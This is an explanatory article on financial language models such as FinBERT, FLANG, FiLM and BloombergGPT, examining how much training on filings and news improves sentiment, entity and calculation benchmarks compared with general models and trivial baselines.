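# Financial Language Models: What Training on Filings and News Adds, and What It Does Not

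## What is a financial language model, and what is the extra training meant to add?

A financial language model is a language model trained on company filings, financial news and similar text, and meant to handle such text better than a general model does. A filing is a report that a company must submit to a regulator; in the United States the main ones are the annual 10-K and the quarterly 10-Q. People in finance want these models mostly for judging whether a piece of news is good or bad for a company, picking names and amounts out of documents, and answering questions about a company's accounts. Two of the best known are FinBERT, which a master's student at the University of Amsterdam built in 2019, and BloombergGPT, which the data company Bloomberg described in 2023.

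### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues report in *BloombergGPT* (2023) that a token in that model's training data averages just under five characters. BloombergGPT's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, so 10,000 takes six tokens, counting the comma. Bloomberg's team hoped this would help the model handle numbers better.

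A language model is trained to predict the tokens in a text. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (131,072 of them for BloombergGPT), and training then adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that the token that actually appears in the text would get a higher probability next time. The loss for each prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. The held-out loss is the average loss on text the model has never seen, and lower is better. Because the correct tokens are already in the text, nobody has to label the data, and developers can train on hundreds of billions of tokens.

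One of the two common designs is the encoder model, which reads a whole passage at once. BERT, the Google model that FinBERT is built on, learned by predicting a random 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. Encoder models do not write text. Instead, a developer attaches a small classifier that labels the passage, for example as "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and trains the two together on labelled examples.

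A generative model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. Repeating that step produces text, so a user can instruct the model with a prompt. The model can also classify text. Wu and colleagues had it assign a probability to each permitted answer and chose the most likely one. They also used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

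### Three ways to specialise a model

The most expensive way is domain pretraining from scratch, which starts from random weights and trains on financial text from the first step. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (Djagba and Younoussi Saley, 2025) reports that a 2020 model called FinBERT-20 was trained this way on 4.9 billion tokens of financial communications, with its own vocabulary. BloombergGPT was also trained from scratch, but only about half of its training text was financial.

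Continued pretraining trains an existing base model further on the same prediction task, now using financial text. *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019) trained BERT on a further 29 million words of Reuters news, less than one per cent of the roughly 3.5 billion words of books and Wikipedia used in BERT's original training.

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples with answers supplied by people or other models. Araci's second step was to train on 3,101 sentences labeled for sentiment. For generative models, the examples are usually instructions paired with good responses. FinLLaMA-Instruct, a recent open model, was trained on 573,000 such pairs. Either kind of further training can cause forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had.

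Most financial models combine two of these steps on top of what the base model could already do, so a good final score does not show which step produced it.

### Why financial text might need special treatment

The oldest argument for the extra training is that some words have a different tone in finance than in ordinary use. Researchers used to measure a report's tone by counting the words that a general-purpose list marked as negative. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, checked this practice on a large sample of 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008. They found that almost three-fourths of the words marked as negative in the widely used Harvard Dictionary are not normally negative in finance. For example, "liability" means a drawback in conversation, but on a balance sheet it means an amount owed, and practically every company has some. Loughran and McDonald drew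 up new word lists for finance.

Improved word lists can still misjudge tone, because it often depends on how words are combined. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013) treats "liability" as neutral by itself and negative when it goes up. Similarly, "profit was 10 million" is neutral, and would be positive only if it said profit had grown.

Wu and colleagues give a different kind of example, a headline announcing that a company will cut 10,000 jobs, which is bad news for the workers but may be good news for the share price. This is weaker support for financial pretraining than it looks. A model can learn the accounting meaning of "liability" from balance sheets, but whether the job cuts count as positive depends on whose viewpoint the questioner has in mind. A sentence in the prompt or a few labelled examples may be enough to specify that viewpoint.

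### Wording, facts and skills

The extra training could add familiarity with wording, facts about companies, or skills such as calculation, but each of these can also come from elsewhere. General models are also trained on a good deal of financial news, so they may already be familiar with the wording. A user can paste the facts into the prompt, where they will be more current than anything the model learned in training. Calculation may improve more with a larger model, or with training on mathematics, than with more financial text.

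One question can call on all of this in unequal parts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, show a page from an annual report of Garmin, the maker of navigation devices, and ask how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006. (Shares vest when employees gain the full right to them.) The page never states the number. It has the total value of the shares vested, $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005, and the average fair value of an option, $20.01 and $9.48. The solution takes three steps:

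- 9,413 ÷ 20.01 ≈ 470
- 8,249 ÷ 9.48 ≈ 870
- 470 − 870 = −400, a fall of about 400 in the report's units

A model needs a grasp of the wording to infer that dividing one quantity by the other gives a count. It also needs the skill to pick four numbers from a crowded page and combine them in the right order. It needs no facts about Garmin because the page supplies them.

The fair way to measure what financial text adds is to train a copy of a base model on that text, treat the original and the copy alike in everything else, and compare their scores on the same questions. Araci ran this comparison for FinBERT. Bloomberg did not train a version of BloombergGPT without the financial half of its training text, and Wu and colleagues instead compared it with other developers' models, which also differed in size and general training text. Comparisons of this second kind are far more common, and they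 mix the effect of financial text with the effects of labelled examples, model size and general progress.

### How the scores work

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can flatter a model when one answer is much commoner than the others, as "neutral" is in financial news. Suppose 100 sentences, of which 60 are neutral, 30 positive and 10 negative, and a model that does this:

| Label | True number | Model flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
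|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 66 | 54 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Positive | 30 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Negative | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of the sentences given a label that truly have it, and recall is the share of the sentences with that label that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Accuracy here is 82%. Macro F1, the plain average of the three F1 scores, is 0.74 because the low score on negative sentences counts for a third of it. Weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its share of the sentences (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.57), is 0.81. A useless model that labeled every sentence neutral would get 60% accuracy, a weighted F1 of 0.45 and a macro F1 of 0.25.

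Araci reports macro F1 and Wu and colleagues report weighted F1 for the same collection of sentences, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Calculation questions have two scores of their own. Execution accuracy is the share of questions the model answers with the right final number, and program accuracy is the share it solves with steps mathematically equivalent to the expert's. Chen and colleagues warn that execution accuracy overstates performance, because a model sometimes gets the right number by chance, and that program accuracy understates it, because some questions have several valid solutions.

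### The six public test sets

The same six collections turn up again and again in this field, and each has quirks that affect what a score on it means.

For the Financial PhraseBank, 16 people with a business background judged sentences from company news as an investor would, using only the sentence itself. They almost never confused positive with negative. Telling positive from neutral was harder, and two annotators agreed about 75% of the time. Malo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating real good news from "company glitter". Researchers report scores both on the full set and on an easier subset, the 2,259 sentences where every annotator agreed.

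FiQA comes from a 2018 competition. In *WWW'18 Open Challenge*, Maia, Handschuh and colleagues (2018) asked entrants to rate the sentiment towards a particular target in a text on a scale from −1 to 1. Wu and colleagues divided that scale into three labels, and later comparisons did the same.

The Headline set contains news headlines about gold. In *Impact of News on the Commodity Market*, Sinha and Khandait (2020) had three experts answer nine yes/no questions about each headline, such as whether it reports a price rise or compares gold with another asset. Some answers are very lopsided. For example, only 82 of more than eleven thousand headlines contain news about a future event other than a price. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a version with only six of the questions, so their scores and Bloomberg's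 come from slightly different tests.

The loan-agreement set contains only eight agreements, five for training and three for testing. Salinas Alvarado, Verspoor and Baldwin took them from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and marked them up for *Domain Adaption of Named Entity Recognition to Support Credit Risk Assessment*. They automatically tagged every "lender" and "borrower" as a person, and about two thirds of the marked items in the test documents are persons, so a model can get much of its score on this set by learning that convention.

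Eleven finance professionals wrote FinQA's questions and the steps of each solution. FinQA includes only pages with at most one table and excludes tables that are long or have complicated layouts, so its pages are tidier than many in a real filing. Other finance professionals answered 91% of a sample correctly, while untrained online workers answered 51% correctly.

*ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) breaks FinQA questions into conversations in which a later question, such as "and what was that sum in 2009?", may make sense only in light of earlier ones. Experts scored 89% and untrained workers 47%. The answers to the official test set are not public, so most researchers use the 421 development conversations instead.

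| Test set | Makers | Source and size | Task | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank (2013) | Malo and colleagues | English news on Helsinki-listed companies; 4,840 sentences | Positive, negative or neutral for an investor | Accuracy, macro or weighted F1 |
| FiQA (2018) | Maia and colleagues | 529 news headlines and 774 microblog posts | Sentiment towards a named target | Weighted F1 |
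| Headline (2020) | Sinha and Khandait | 11,412 headlines on gold, 2000 to 2019 | Nine yes/no questions per headline | Weighted F1, averaged over questions |
| SEC loan agreements (2015) | Salinas Alvarado and colleagues | Eight agreements; 54,256 words | Mark persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names | F1 on whole entities |
| FinQA (2021) | Chen and colleagues | Earnings reports of large US companies, 1999 to 2019; 8,281 questions | Calculate an answer from a page | Execution accuracy |
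| ConvFinQA (2022) | Chen and colleagues | FinQA's reports; 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions | The same, over linked questions | Execution accuracy |

### The main models, 2019 to 2025

Djagba and Younoussi Saley trace the development of financial language models from small encoder models to generative ones. BloombergGPT remains the outlier in cost and scale, while InvestLM, FinTral and the Open-FinLLMs family all adapt general models that others had already paid to train.

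- **2019, FinBERT:** BERT with continued pretraining on Reuters news, then fine-tuning for sentiment.
- **2020, FinBERT-20:** a separate encoder model, trained from scratch on financial communications.
- **2022, FLANG:** an encoder model whose training hides financial terms in particular.
- **2023, BloombergGPT:** a closed generative model with 50 billion parameters (weights), trained from scratch on mixed text.
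- **2023, FinGPT:** an open-source project built around financial data from the web.
- **2023, FinMA:** an open model fine-tuned on financial instructions.
- **2023, InvestLM:** Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, adapted to investment tasks.
- **2024, FinTral:** built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and able to take in tables and images as well as text.
- **2025, Open-FinLLMs:** a family based on Llama 3, with continued pretraining on 52 billion tokens; it includes FinLLaMA and FinLLaMA-Instruct.
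- **2025, Fin-R1:** a 7-billion-parameter model for financial reasoning, fine-tuned on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

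## How much did the financial text add to FinBERT?

At least three research groups have named a model FinBERT, and each trained its model on different text. Araci (2019) used Reuters news. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used company filings, stock analysts' reports and transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives take questions from investors and analysts. Their paper is *FinBERT: A Pretrained Language Model for Financial Communications*, and Djagba and Younoussi Saley call the model FinBERT-20. Two of these three researchers published a later paper on the subject in an accounting journal, *FinBERT: A Large Language Model for Extracting Information from Financial Text* (Huang, Wang and Yang, 2023). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) used web articles and Reddit discussions for the third model, presented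 in *FinBERT: A Pre-trained Financial Language Representation Model for Financial Text Mining*.

| FinBERT | Financial text | Amount | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Araci, 2019 | Reuters news, 2008 to 2010 | 29 million words | Continued pretraining of BERT |
| Yang, Uy and Huang, 2020 | 10-K and 10-Q filings; earnings calls; analyst reports | 2.5, 1.3 and 1.1 billion tokens | One version by continued pretraining, another from scratch with its own vocabulary |
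| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Financial news and web articles; Yahoo Finance; Reddit | 6.4, 4.7 and 1.6 billion words | From scratch, together with BERT's original 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |

Liu's group had more than 400 times as much financial text as Araci, so a result for one FinBERT may not hold for another. This section starts with Araci's model because he tested it with and without the financial text.

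### Araci's recipe

Araci began with BERT-base, the smaller of Google's two versions, which has 12 layers and about 110 million weights. He searched a Reuters collection of 1.8 million articles for financial keywords and kept 46,143 of them, partly because he had limited computing power. He then trained BERT further on these articles, using its original word-prediction task.

Araci then added a classifier. BERT places a special marker in front of every passage, and its last layer turns that marker into 768 numbers that depend on the whole passage. The classifier was a single layer that converted those numbers into a probability for each of the three labels. Araci trained it together with the rest of the model on PhraseBank sentences.

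To limit forgetting in this last step, Araci borrowed three precautions from ULMFiT, an earlier method for adapting language models:

- The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, rises at first and then falls.
- Each layer learns at 0.85 times the rate of the layer above it, so the lower layers change least.
- Only the classifier changes at the start. After each third of a pass through the training sentences, the next layer down starts to change too. This is gradual unfreezing.

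The model scored 0.83 on PhraseBank with none of these precautions and 0.86 with all three. Gradual unfreezing mattered most. The model scored 0.81 when Araci used only the rising and falling learning rate, and 0.86 once he added unfreezing.

### The same model without the Reuters text

Araci's main result for FinBERT was an accuracy of 0.86 on all 4,845 sentences in his copy of PhraseBank, and 0.97 on the sentences where every annotator agreed. As a control, he put plain BERT through the same fine-tuning. He also tried a version whose further training in predicting hidden words used only the PhraseBank training sentences.

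| Extra text before fine-tuning | Loss | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PhraseBank training sentences | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Reuters news | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The Reuters text added one point of accuracy and nothing to macro F1. A few thousand sentences from the same source as the test set did about as well as 29 million words of news.

One percentage point of accuracy is about 48 of the 4,845 sentences. Araci used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the sentences into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the others. If every sentence was scored once, an accuracy of 0.86 has a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 4,845), or half a percentage point, and the gap between two independent scores like this has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The standard error of the gap is probably lower here because both models were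 tested on the same sentences, but calculating it would require the number of sentences that one model got right and the other got wrong, which Araci does not give. He also rounds to two decimals, so the unrounded gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two points.

Besides sampling noise, a model's score varies slightly when it is fine-tuned again from a different random starting point. Choe, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Corpus Diversity on Financial Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned each of their models three times. The standard deviation of PhraseBank accuracy was 1.3 points for plain BERT and 0.8 for Araci's FinBERT. This variation is as large as the gain Araci measured.

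Araci wrote that he "couldn't conclude" that the financial text made a significant difference, and suggested that BERT was already so good at the task that there was little room to improve. Plain BERT did score 0.96 on the sentences where all the annotators agreed, but his explanation fits the other sentences less well. If the same model produced both of FinBERT's headline scores, it got only about 76% of the remaining 2,583 sentences right. The annotators disagreed on these sentences, though, so some of the errors are disputed labels, which training on more Reuters news would not correct.

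### What produced the jump over older methods

FinBERT beat earlier systems on PhraseBank by a wide margin, and most of that margin was there before any Reuters text. Araci's strongest comparisons use the same labelled sentences throughout:

| Model | Language-model pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | None, only ready-made representations of single words | 0.71 |
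| LSTM with ELMo | General text, used only for the input layer | 0.75 |
| ULMFiT | General text, then the Reuters articles | 0.83 |
| Plain BERT | General text | 0.85 |
| FinBERT | General text, then the Reuters articles | 0.86 |

Plain BERT scored 14 points higher than the plain LSTM, and training BERT further on the Reuters articles added one more point. ULMFiT was also trained on the Reuters articles but scored below plain BERT. Araci cautions that he tuned the other methods less thoroughly than BERT, so the gaps between methods are approximate.

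The labels were just as necessary. When Araci kept all of FinBERT's layers fixed and trained only the classifier on top, accuracy was 0.52, worse than labelling every sentence neutral (0.59), though the classifier may have needed more than six passes through the training data. Training the top layer as well raised accuracy to 0.81, and training every layer raised it to 0.86. Pretraining had left useful information in the weights, but the model needed about 3,100 labelled sentences to turn it into judgements about share prices.

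With 250 labeled examples, FinBERT reached an accuracy of about 80%, and both FinBERT and ULMFiT had a lower test loss than the LSTMs trained on the full set. With 100 examples, every method did badly. Araci left plain BERT out of this experiment, so it measures the value of pretraining in general when labels are scarce, but not how much the financial text added.

Training on more news would probably not have fixed the type of error that Araci describes as the most common. In one example, a company reports a pre-tax loss of 0.3 million euros, compared with a loss of 2.2 million in the first quarter of 2005. The annotators marked the sentence positive because the loss had shrunk, but FinBERT labelled it negative. The model does not work out which figure is larger, and the sentence has no word like "increased" to show the direction, although FinBERT gets many similar sentences right. Predicting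 hidden words helps a model learn which words go with "loss", but comparing two figures is a different skill. Only 5% of FinBERT's errors confused positive with negative, while 73% confused positive with neutral, the distinction that human annotators also found hardest.

### Larger gains with other text and fewer labels

The Hong Kong group found a bigger effect. Yang, Uy and Huang compared plain BERT with their own models on three sentiment sets: PhraseBank, FiQA (1,111 texts, which they reduced to two labels) and 10,000 sentences from analyst reports. They split each set at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, did this ten times and averaged the accuracy. These are the results for "uncased" models, which ignore capital letters:

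| Test set | Plain BERT | Continued pretraining | From scratch, with financial vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | 0.835 | 0.870 | 0.872 |
| FiQA | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.844 |
| Analyst sentences | 0.850 | 0.880 | 0.887 |

Continued pretraining adds three to four points on the two larger sets and nearly seven on FiQA, the smallest. The version trained from scratch took four times as many training steps, and its vocabulary, drawn from financial text, shared only 41% of its entries with BERT's. These changes made a real difference only on FiQA. The paper reports much larger improvements, up to 29%, but these compare the best financial model with the version of BERT that keeps capital letters, which did unusually badly (0.755 on PhraseBank).

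The result on analyst sentences may be slightly inflated, because some of the test sentences may have been in the pretraining text, though without their labels. Both the test sentences and the 488,494 analyst reports used for pretraining come from the Investext database. This would not affect the results on PhraseBank or FiQA.

In a later accounting study, Huang, Wang and Yang tested FinBERT on sentences from analyst reports that researchers had labelled, comparing it with Loughran and McDonald's word lists, several older machine-learning methods and Google's original BERT. They found that FinBERT outperformed all of these methods, especially when the training sample was small and when the text contained financial words that are uncommon in general writing. FinBERT was also better at identifying positive or negative sentences that the other algorithms mislabelled as neutral.

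Both conditions make sense given how the training works. Thousands of labelled sentences will include most of the common financial terms, so the classifier can learn their tone directly. With only a few hundred, many terms will appear for the first time in the test, and the classifier has to rely on what the model learned about them in pretraining. A general model's training text may use "impairment" mostly in a medical sense, while filings use it alongside write-downs and losses. FiQA, with the fewest labels and the largest gain, fits this account. So does PhraseBank under Araci's recipe, with 3,101 labelled sentences of fairly plain company news and almost no gain, though his far smaller Reuters collection may also explain that result.

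The choice of labels also matters outside the test sets. Huang, Wang and Yang estimate that other approaches understate the informativeness of earnings call text by at least 18% compared with FinBERT. That figure includes FinBERT's advantage over word lists and older methods, so it does not measure what the financial text added to BERT.

### Gains that mix text with training method

Liu and colleagues' FinBERT has the highest PhraseBank scores of the three, 0.91 for a base-size model and 0.94 for a larger one. It is hard to say how much of this is due to their 12.7 billion words of financial text, because they also replaced BERT's two training tasks with six. The model had to fill in hidden spans and predict which words were capitalised, which words recurred elsewhere in the passage, the original order of shuffled sentences, how far apart two sentences had been, and whether a question and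 an answer belonged together.

One experiment in the FinBERT paper suggests that the training tasks account for much of FinBERT's advantage over BERT. Both models were trained on the same random fifth of the financial text, and FinBERT scored 0.89 on sentiment while BERT scored 0.84. The quantity of financial text can't explain this five-point gap, because it was the same for both models.

Some of their numbers should also be read with care. They report the mean squared error and R² (the share of the variation in the human scores that the model accounts for) on FiQA's social-media posts and headlines. For headlines, the larger model has an error of 0.38 and an R² of 0.77. With the usual definition of R², these imply that the human scores have a variance of 0.38 ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 1.65, but scores on a scale from −1 to 1 cannot have a variance above 1. At least one of the figures must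 be wrong or use a different scale.

Shah, Chawla and colleagues (2022) separate the effect of the financial text more cleanly in *When FLUE Meets FLANG*. Their model, FLANG, starts from a general encoder model and adds both more text (filings, earnings calls, analyst reports, and news from Reuters and Bloomberg) and a change in which words the training hides. They compiled a dictionary of more than 8,200 financial terms, hid these more often than random selection would, and hid phrases such as "margin call" as one unit, while keeping the total at 15% of tokens. They then scored the plain model, the model with the added text, and the model with both changes.

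| Starting model | Plain | With financial text | With text and financial masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 0.844 | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| SpanBERT (trained to predict whole phrases) | 0.852 | 0.901 | 0.904 |
| ELECTRA (trained to spot replaced words) | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.914 |

The figures are PhraseBank accuracy, averaged over three runs. The financial text alone adds three to five and a half points, and the special masking adds up to one more. ELECTRA, the most accurate model before the added training, gained the least. On the gold headlines, the text raised BERT's average F1 only from 0.967 to 0.968. Shah and colleagues also found small gains in identifying names, and suggest that financial text does not help on tasks that need no financial knowledge.

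### The retest

Choe and colleagues fine-tuned the published models with the same procedure and the same data. They built their own model, FiLM, by further pretraining RoBERTa (a successor to BERT trained for longer on a larger amount of general text) on 2.4 billion tokens from ten financial sources. The table compares their PhraseBank results with those of the earlier groups.

| Who ran the test | General model | Accuracy | Financial model | Accuracy | Gain |
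|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araci | BERT | 85 | His FinBERT | 86 | 1 |
| Yang, Uy and Huang | BERT, uncased | 83.5 | Their FinBERT, continued pretraining | 87.0 | 3.5 |
| Shah and colleagues | BERT | 85.6 | FLANG-BERT | 91.2 | 5.6 |
| Choe and colleagues | BERT | 83.3 | Araci's FinBERT | 85.3 | 2.0 |
| Choe and colleagues | BERT | 83.3 | Yang, Uy and Huang's FinBERT | 83.7 | 0.4 |
| Choe and colleagues | BERT | 83.3 | FLANG-BERT | 84.8 | 1.5 |
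| Choe and colleagues | RoBERTa | 85.3 | FLANG-RoBERTa | 83.9 | −1.4 |
| Choe and colleagues | RoBERTa | 85.3 | FiLM | 86.3 | 1.0 |

FLANG's advantage over BERT shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, and the Hong Kong model's from 3.5 to 0.4. The two groups that tested FLANG split PhraseBank differently and searched different training settings, and it is unclear which difference accounts for the drop. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, without adding any financial text, raised the score by two points, as much as the best of the older financial models did.

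FiLM's gain on PhraseBank is one point on 726 test sentences, or about seven sentences, which is too small to mean much by itself. More persuasively, FiLM beat plain RoBERTa on all six tasks that Choe and colleagues tried, by 0.4 to 2.3 points. If the financial text made no difference, six wins out of six would happen by luck about once in 64 attempts. The extra pretraining took only one graphics card and finished within 24 hours.

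### Which financial text helps

Filings are the most obvious thing to train a financial model on, and they seem to be the least useful per token for judging tone. Yang, Uy and Huang trained separate copies of the BERT that keeps capital letters on each of their three sources:

| Pretraining text | Tokens | PhraseBank | FiQA | Analyst sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.755 | 0.653 | 0.840 |
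| Filings | 2.5 billion | 0.835 | 0.707 | 0.845 |
| Earnings calls | 1.3 billion | 0.843 | 0.731 | 0.862 |
| Analyst reports | 1.1 billion | 0.845 | 0.744 | 0.871 |
| All three | 4.9 billion | 0.856 | 0.767 | 0.872 |

The smallest source gave the best result on every test, and on analyst sentences, adding the other 3.8 billion tokens brought almost no improvement. Yang, Uy and Huang cite earlier research on how repetitive 10-Ks are. When Choe and colleagues removed repeated sentences from their own collection, they cut 40% of the sentences in the filings, compared with 2% in the earnings calls.

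The variety of sources mattered more than the volume of text in their experiments. They sorted the sources into five groups (news, filings, earnings calls, research abstracts, and a small remainder of glossaries and consumer finance articles) and trained a copy of RoBERTa on every combination. Average F1 over four tasks rose with the number of groups. A stronger test used three tasks built from documents filed with the SEC, where training on filings should help most. A model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of filings alone did slightly worse on all three than one trained on 2.1 billion tokens from the other four groups. Increasing the filings from 0.3 billion to 3.1 billion tokens improved each of the three scores by less than half a point.

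Newer work under the same name has used more text and relied more heavily on analyst reports. *FinBERT2* (2025) presents a Chinese model pretrained on 32 billion tokens, of which 16 billion are from analyst reports, 9.6 billion from news and 6.4 billion from company announcements. The model's vocabulary gained 14,000 entries, including company names such as BYD.

A poor choice of training text can also make a model worse. In the retest by Choe and colleagues, plain BERT answered 53.1% of FinQA's calculation questions correctly, Araci's FinBERT 50.0% and the Hong Kong model 40.5%. Forgetting some of BERT's general training is a plausible cause for Araci's model. The Hong Kong model with its own vocabulary had less to forget, because Yang, Uy and Huang trained it from scratch, without the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT. FiLM, which kept RoBERTa's general training and added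 a broad mix of financial text, reached 61.4%, against 59.1% for RoBERTa.

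## What did half a training run of financial text do for BloombergGPT?

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on text that was 51% financial. In 2023 the model scored higher than three general models on most financial tests, often by a wide margin. The financial text's contribution to that margin is harder to determine than it was for FinBERT, because Bloomberg has no version of the model trained without that text, and on many of the tests the general models scored lower than a program that always gives the same answer.

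### The training mix

The financial half, which Wu and colleagues call FinPile, comes from English documents that Bloomberg had gathered for its data business. The other half is public text that developers of general models also use.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from financially relevant sites | 298 | 42.0% |
| News from other organisations | 38 | 5.3% |
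| Company filings | 14 | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 9 | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 | 0.7% |
| **All financial text** | **363** | **51.3%** |
| The Pile (a public mix of web pages, books, code and papers) | 184 | 25.9% |
| C4 (a cleaned general web crawl) | 138 | 19.5% |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 3.4% |
| **All public text** | **345** | **48.7%** |

Most of the "financial" half is therefore web text. Bloomberg chose websites with financially relevant information and sorted them mainly by region, so the kinds of document vary widely. Filings, news, press releases and Bloomberg's own writing make up only 9.3% of the full training mix. The filings contain 14 billion tokens, nearly six times as many as the filings the Hong Kong group used for its FinBERT, but they are only about 2% of the mix.

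Wu and colleagues explain that they mixed financial and general text because they hoped one model could handle Bloomberg's very wide range of language tasks and still do well on finance. That range suits a general model, but most of the tasks concern finance, where earlier work on specialised models suggested that a general model would fall short.

The amount of financial text also helped determine the model's size. Bloomberg had a budget of 1.3 million GPU hours, each equal to one graphics processor running for an hour. For that budget, rules published by DeepMind researchers in 2022 recommended a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.1 trillion tokens. Bloomberg had only about 700 billion tokens. Adding public text would have made up the difference, but Wu and colleagues did not want finance to fall below half of the total. They kept the 50 billion parameters, accepted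 the smaller amount of text, and reserved about 30% of the budget for failures.

### Three attempts and 53 days

Bloomberg needed the reserve because its first two training attempts ran into trouble. In the first, the team fed in the financial text in date order so that newer facts would override older ones. After a week the model had almost stopped improving. The team shuffled the text and started again, though it never established that the date order was to blame. In the second attempt, the corrections to the weights began to grow steadily after about four and a half days. The team tried four fixes that failed, and found a bug in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training.

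The third attempt ran smoothly for 42 days, until the held-out loss stopped falling. The team lowered the learning rate, saw little further progress, and ended the run. The final model had trained on 569 billion of the mix's 709 billion tokens, about 80%, in about 53 days on 512 GPUs.

*Data-centric FinGPT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training BloombergGPT took about 0.65 million GPU hours, which would cost $2.67 million at Amazon's price of roughly $4.10 an hour. That is what 512 GPUs use in 53 days (512 × 53 × 24 ≈ 651,000), so the estimate covers only the successful run and leaves out the abandoned attempts, the staff and the decades of work spent collecting the text. At the same price, Bloomberg's whole budget of GPU hours would have cost about $5.3 million.

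These figures may explain why Wu and colleagues trained no version without FinPile, though they do not give a reason. A second full run would have taken another 0.65 million GPU hours, and the two runs together would have used up the entire budget. Two much smaller models, one trained on the full mix and the other on public text alone, would have needed less compute and given at least a rough measure of what the financial half added.

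### Predicting filings it had not seen

In the first test, Wu and colleagues measured loss on held-out financial documents dated later than anything in the training text, after removing any that duplicated training text. They report the loss in bits per byte instead of bits per token because each model divides text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer, harder predictions. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes puts all the models on the same scale.

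BloombergGPT had the lowest loss on every type of document, and its lead was widest on filings. Wu and colleagues expected it to do best and describe this comparison as mainly a sanity check. They suggest that the gap on filings is large because companies usually publish them as PDFs, which the public training collections leave out.

A model can lower its loss on filings without learning to analyse them. Filings are full of stock sentences, such as "The accompanying notes are an integral part of the financial statements." Suppose that sentence takes 12 tokens. A model that has seen it thousands of times in training might give each token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits per token, while a model that has rarely seen it might give each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 2 bits. The first model's loss on the whole sentence is about 22 bits lower. Now suppose that a table ends in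 a three-digit total. A model that can add the column predicts the digits with certainty, while one that guesses at random has a loss of 3.3 bits per digit, or about 10 bits in all. On these assumptions, knowing the stock sentence lowers the loss more than twice as much as being able to add the column.

Filings are also highly repetitive, as Choe and colleagues found, so there is a lot to memorise. BloombergGPT may also have benefited from familiar layout, since Bloomberg converts filings to text with its own software and presumably processed the test and training documents the same way.

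### Five public tests

On the ability tests, Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models that they could run themselves. These were GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI; OPT-66B from Meta; and BLOOM-176B from BigScience, an international research project. All four models received the same prompts, which contained solved examples but no description of the task. The sentiment and headline prompts had five examples each, and the ConvFinQA prompt had one complete solved conversation.

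The last column below, calculated from the label counts published by Wu and colleagues, gives the score of a program that ignores the text and always chooses the most common answer.

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT-66B | BLOOM-176B | Commonest answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFinQA (exact answers) | 43.4 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 36.3 | not applicable |
| FiQA (weighted F1) | 75.1 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 45.0 |
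| PhraseBank (weighted F1) | 51.1 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 50.3 | 44.4 |
| Headline (weighted F1) | 82.2 | 73.2 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

The fifth test was finding names in loan agreements, where GPT-NeoX came out 0.2 points ahead of BloombergGPT.

PhraseBank shows why the last column matters. Bloomberg's test set has 970 sentences, of which 577 are neutral. On the neutral sentences, a program that always answers "neutral" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 577 ÷ 970, or 0.595, so its F1 is 2 × 0.595 × 1 ÷ 1.595, or 0.746. Its F1 on positive and negative sentences is 0. Weighting each label's F1 by its share of the sentences gives 0.595 × 0.746, or 0.444.

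BloombergGPT's 51.1 is less than seven points above that. Its lead over BLOOM is 0.8 points, or about eight of the 970 test sentences, and the standard error of a single score on that many sentences is about 1.6 points. Plain BERT, which is more than 400 times smaller than BloombergGPT, labelled 85% of Araci's copy of PhraseBank correctly after training on about 3,100 labelled sentences. The two results use different measures and different test sentences, but that cannot account for a gap of more than 30 points. Wu and colleagues left out scores from single-task models because other researchers had tested those models under a different set-up.

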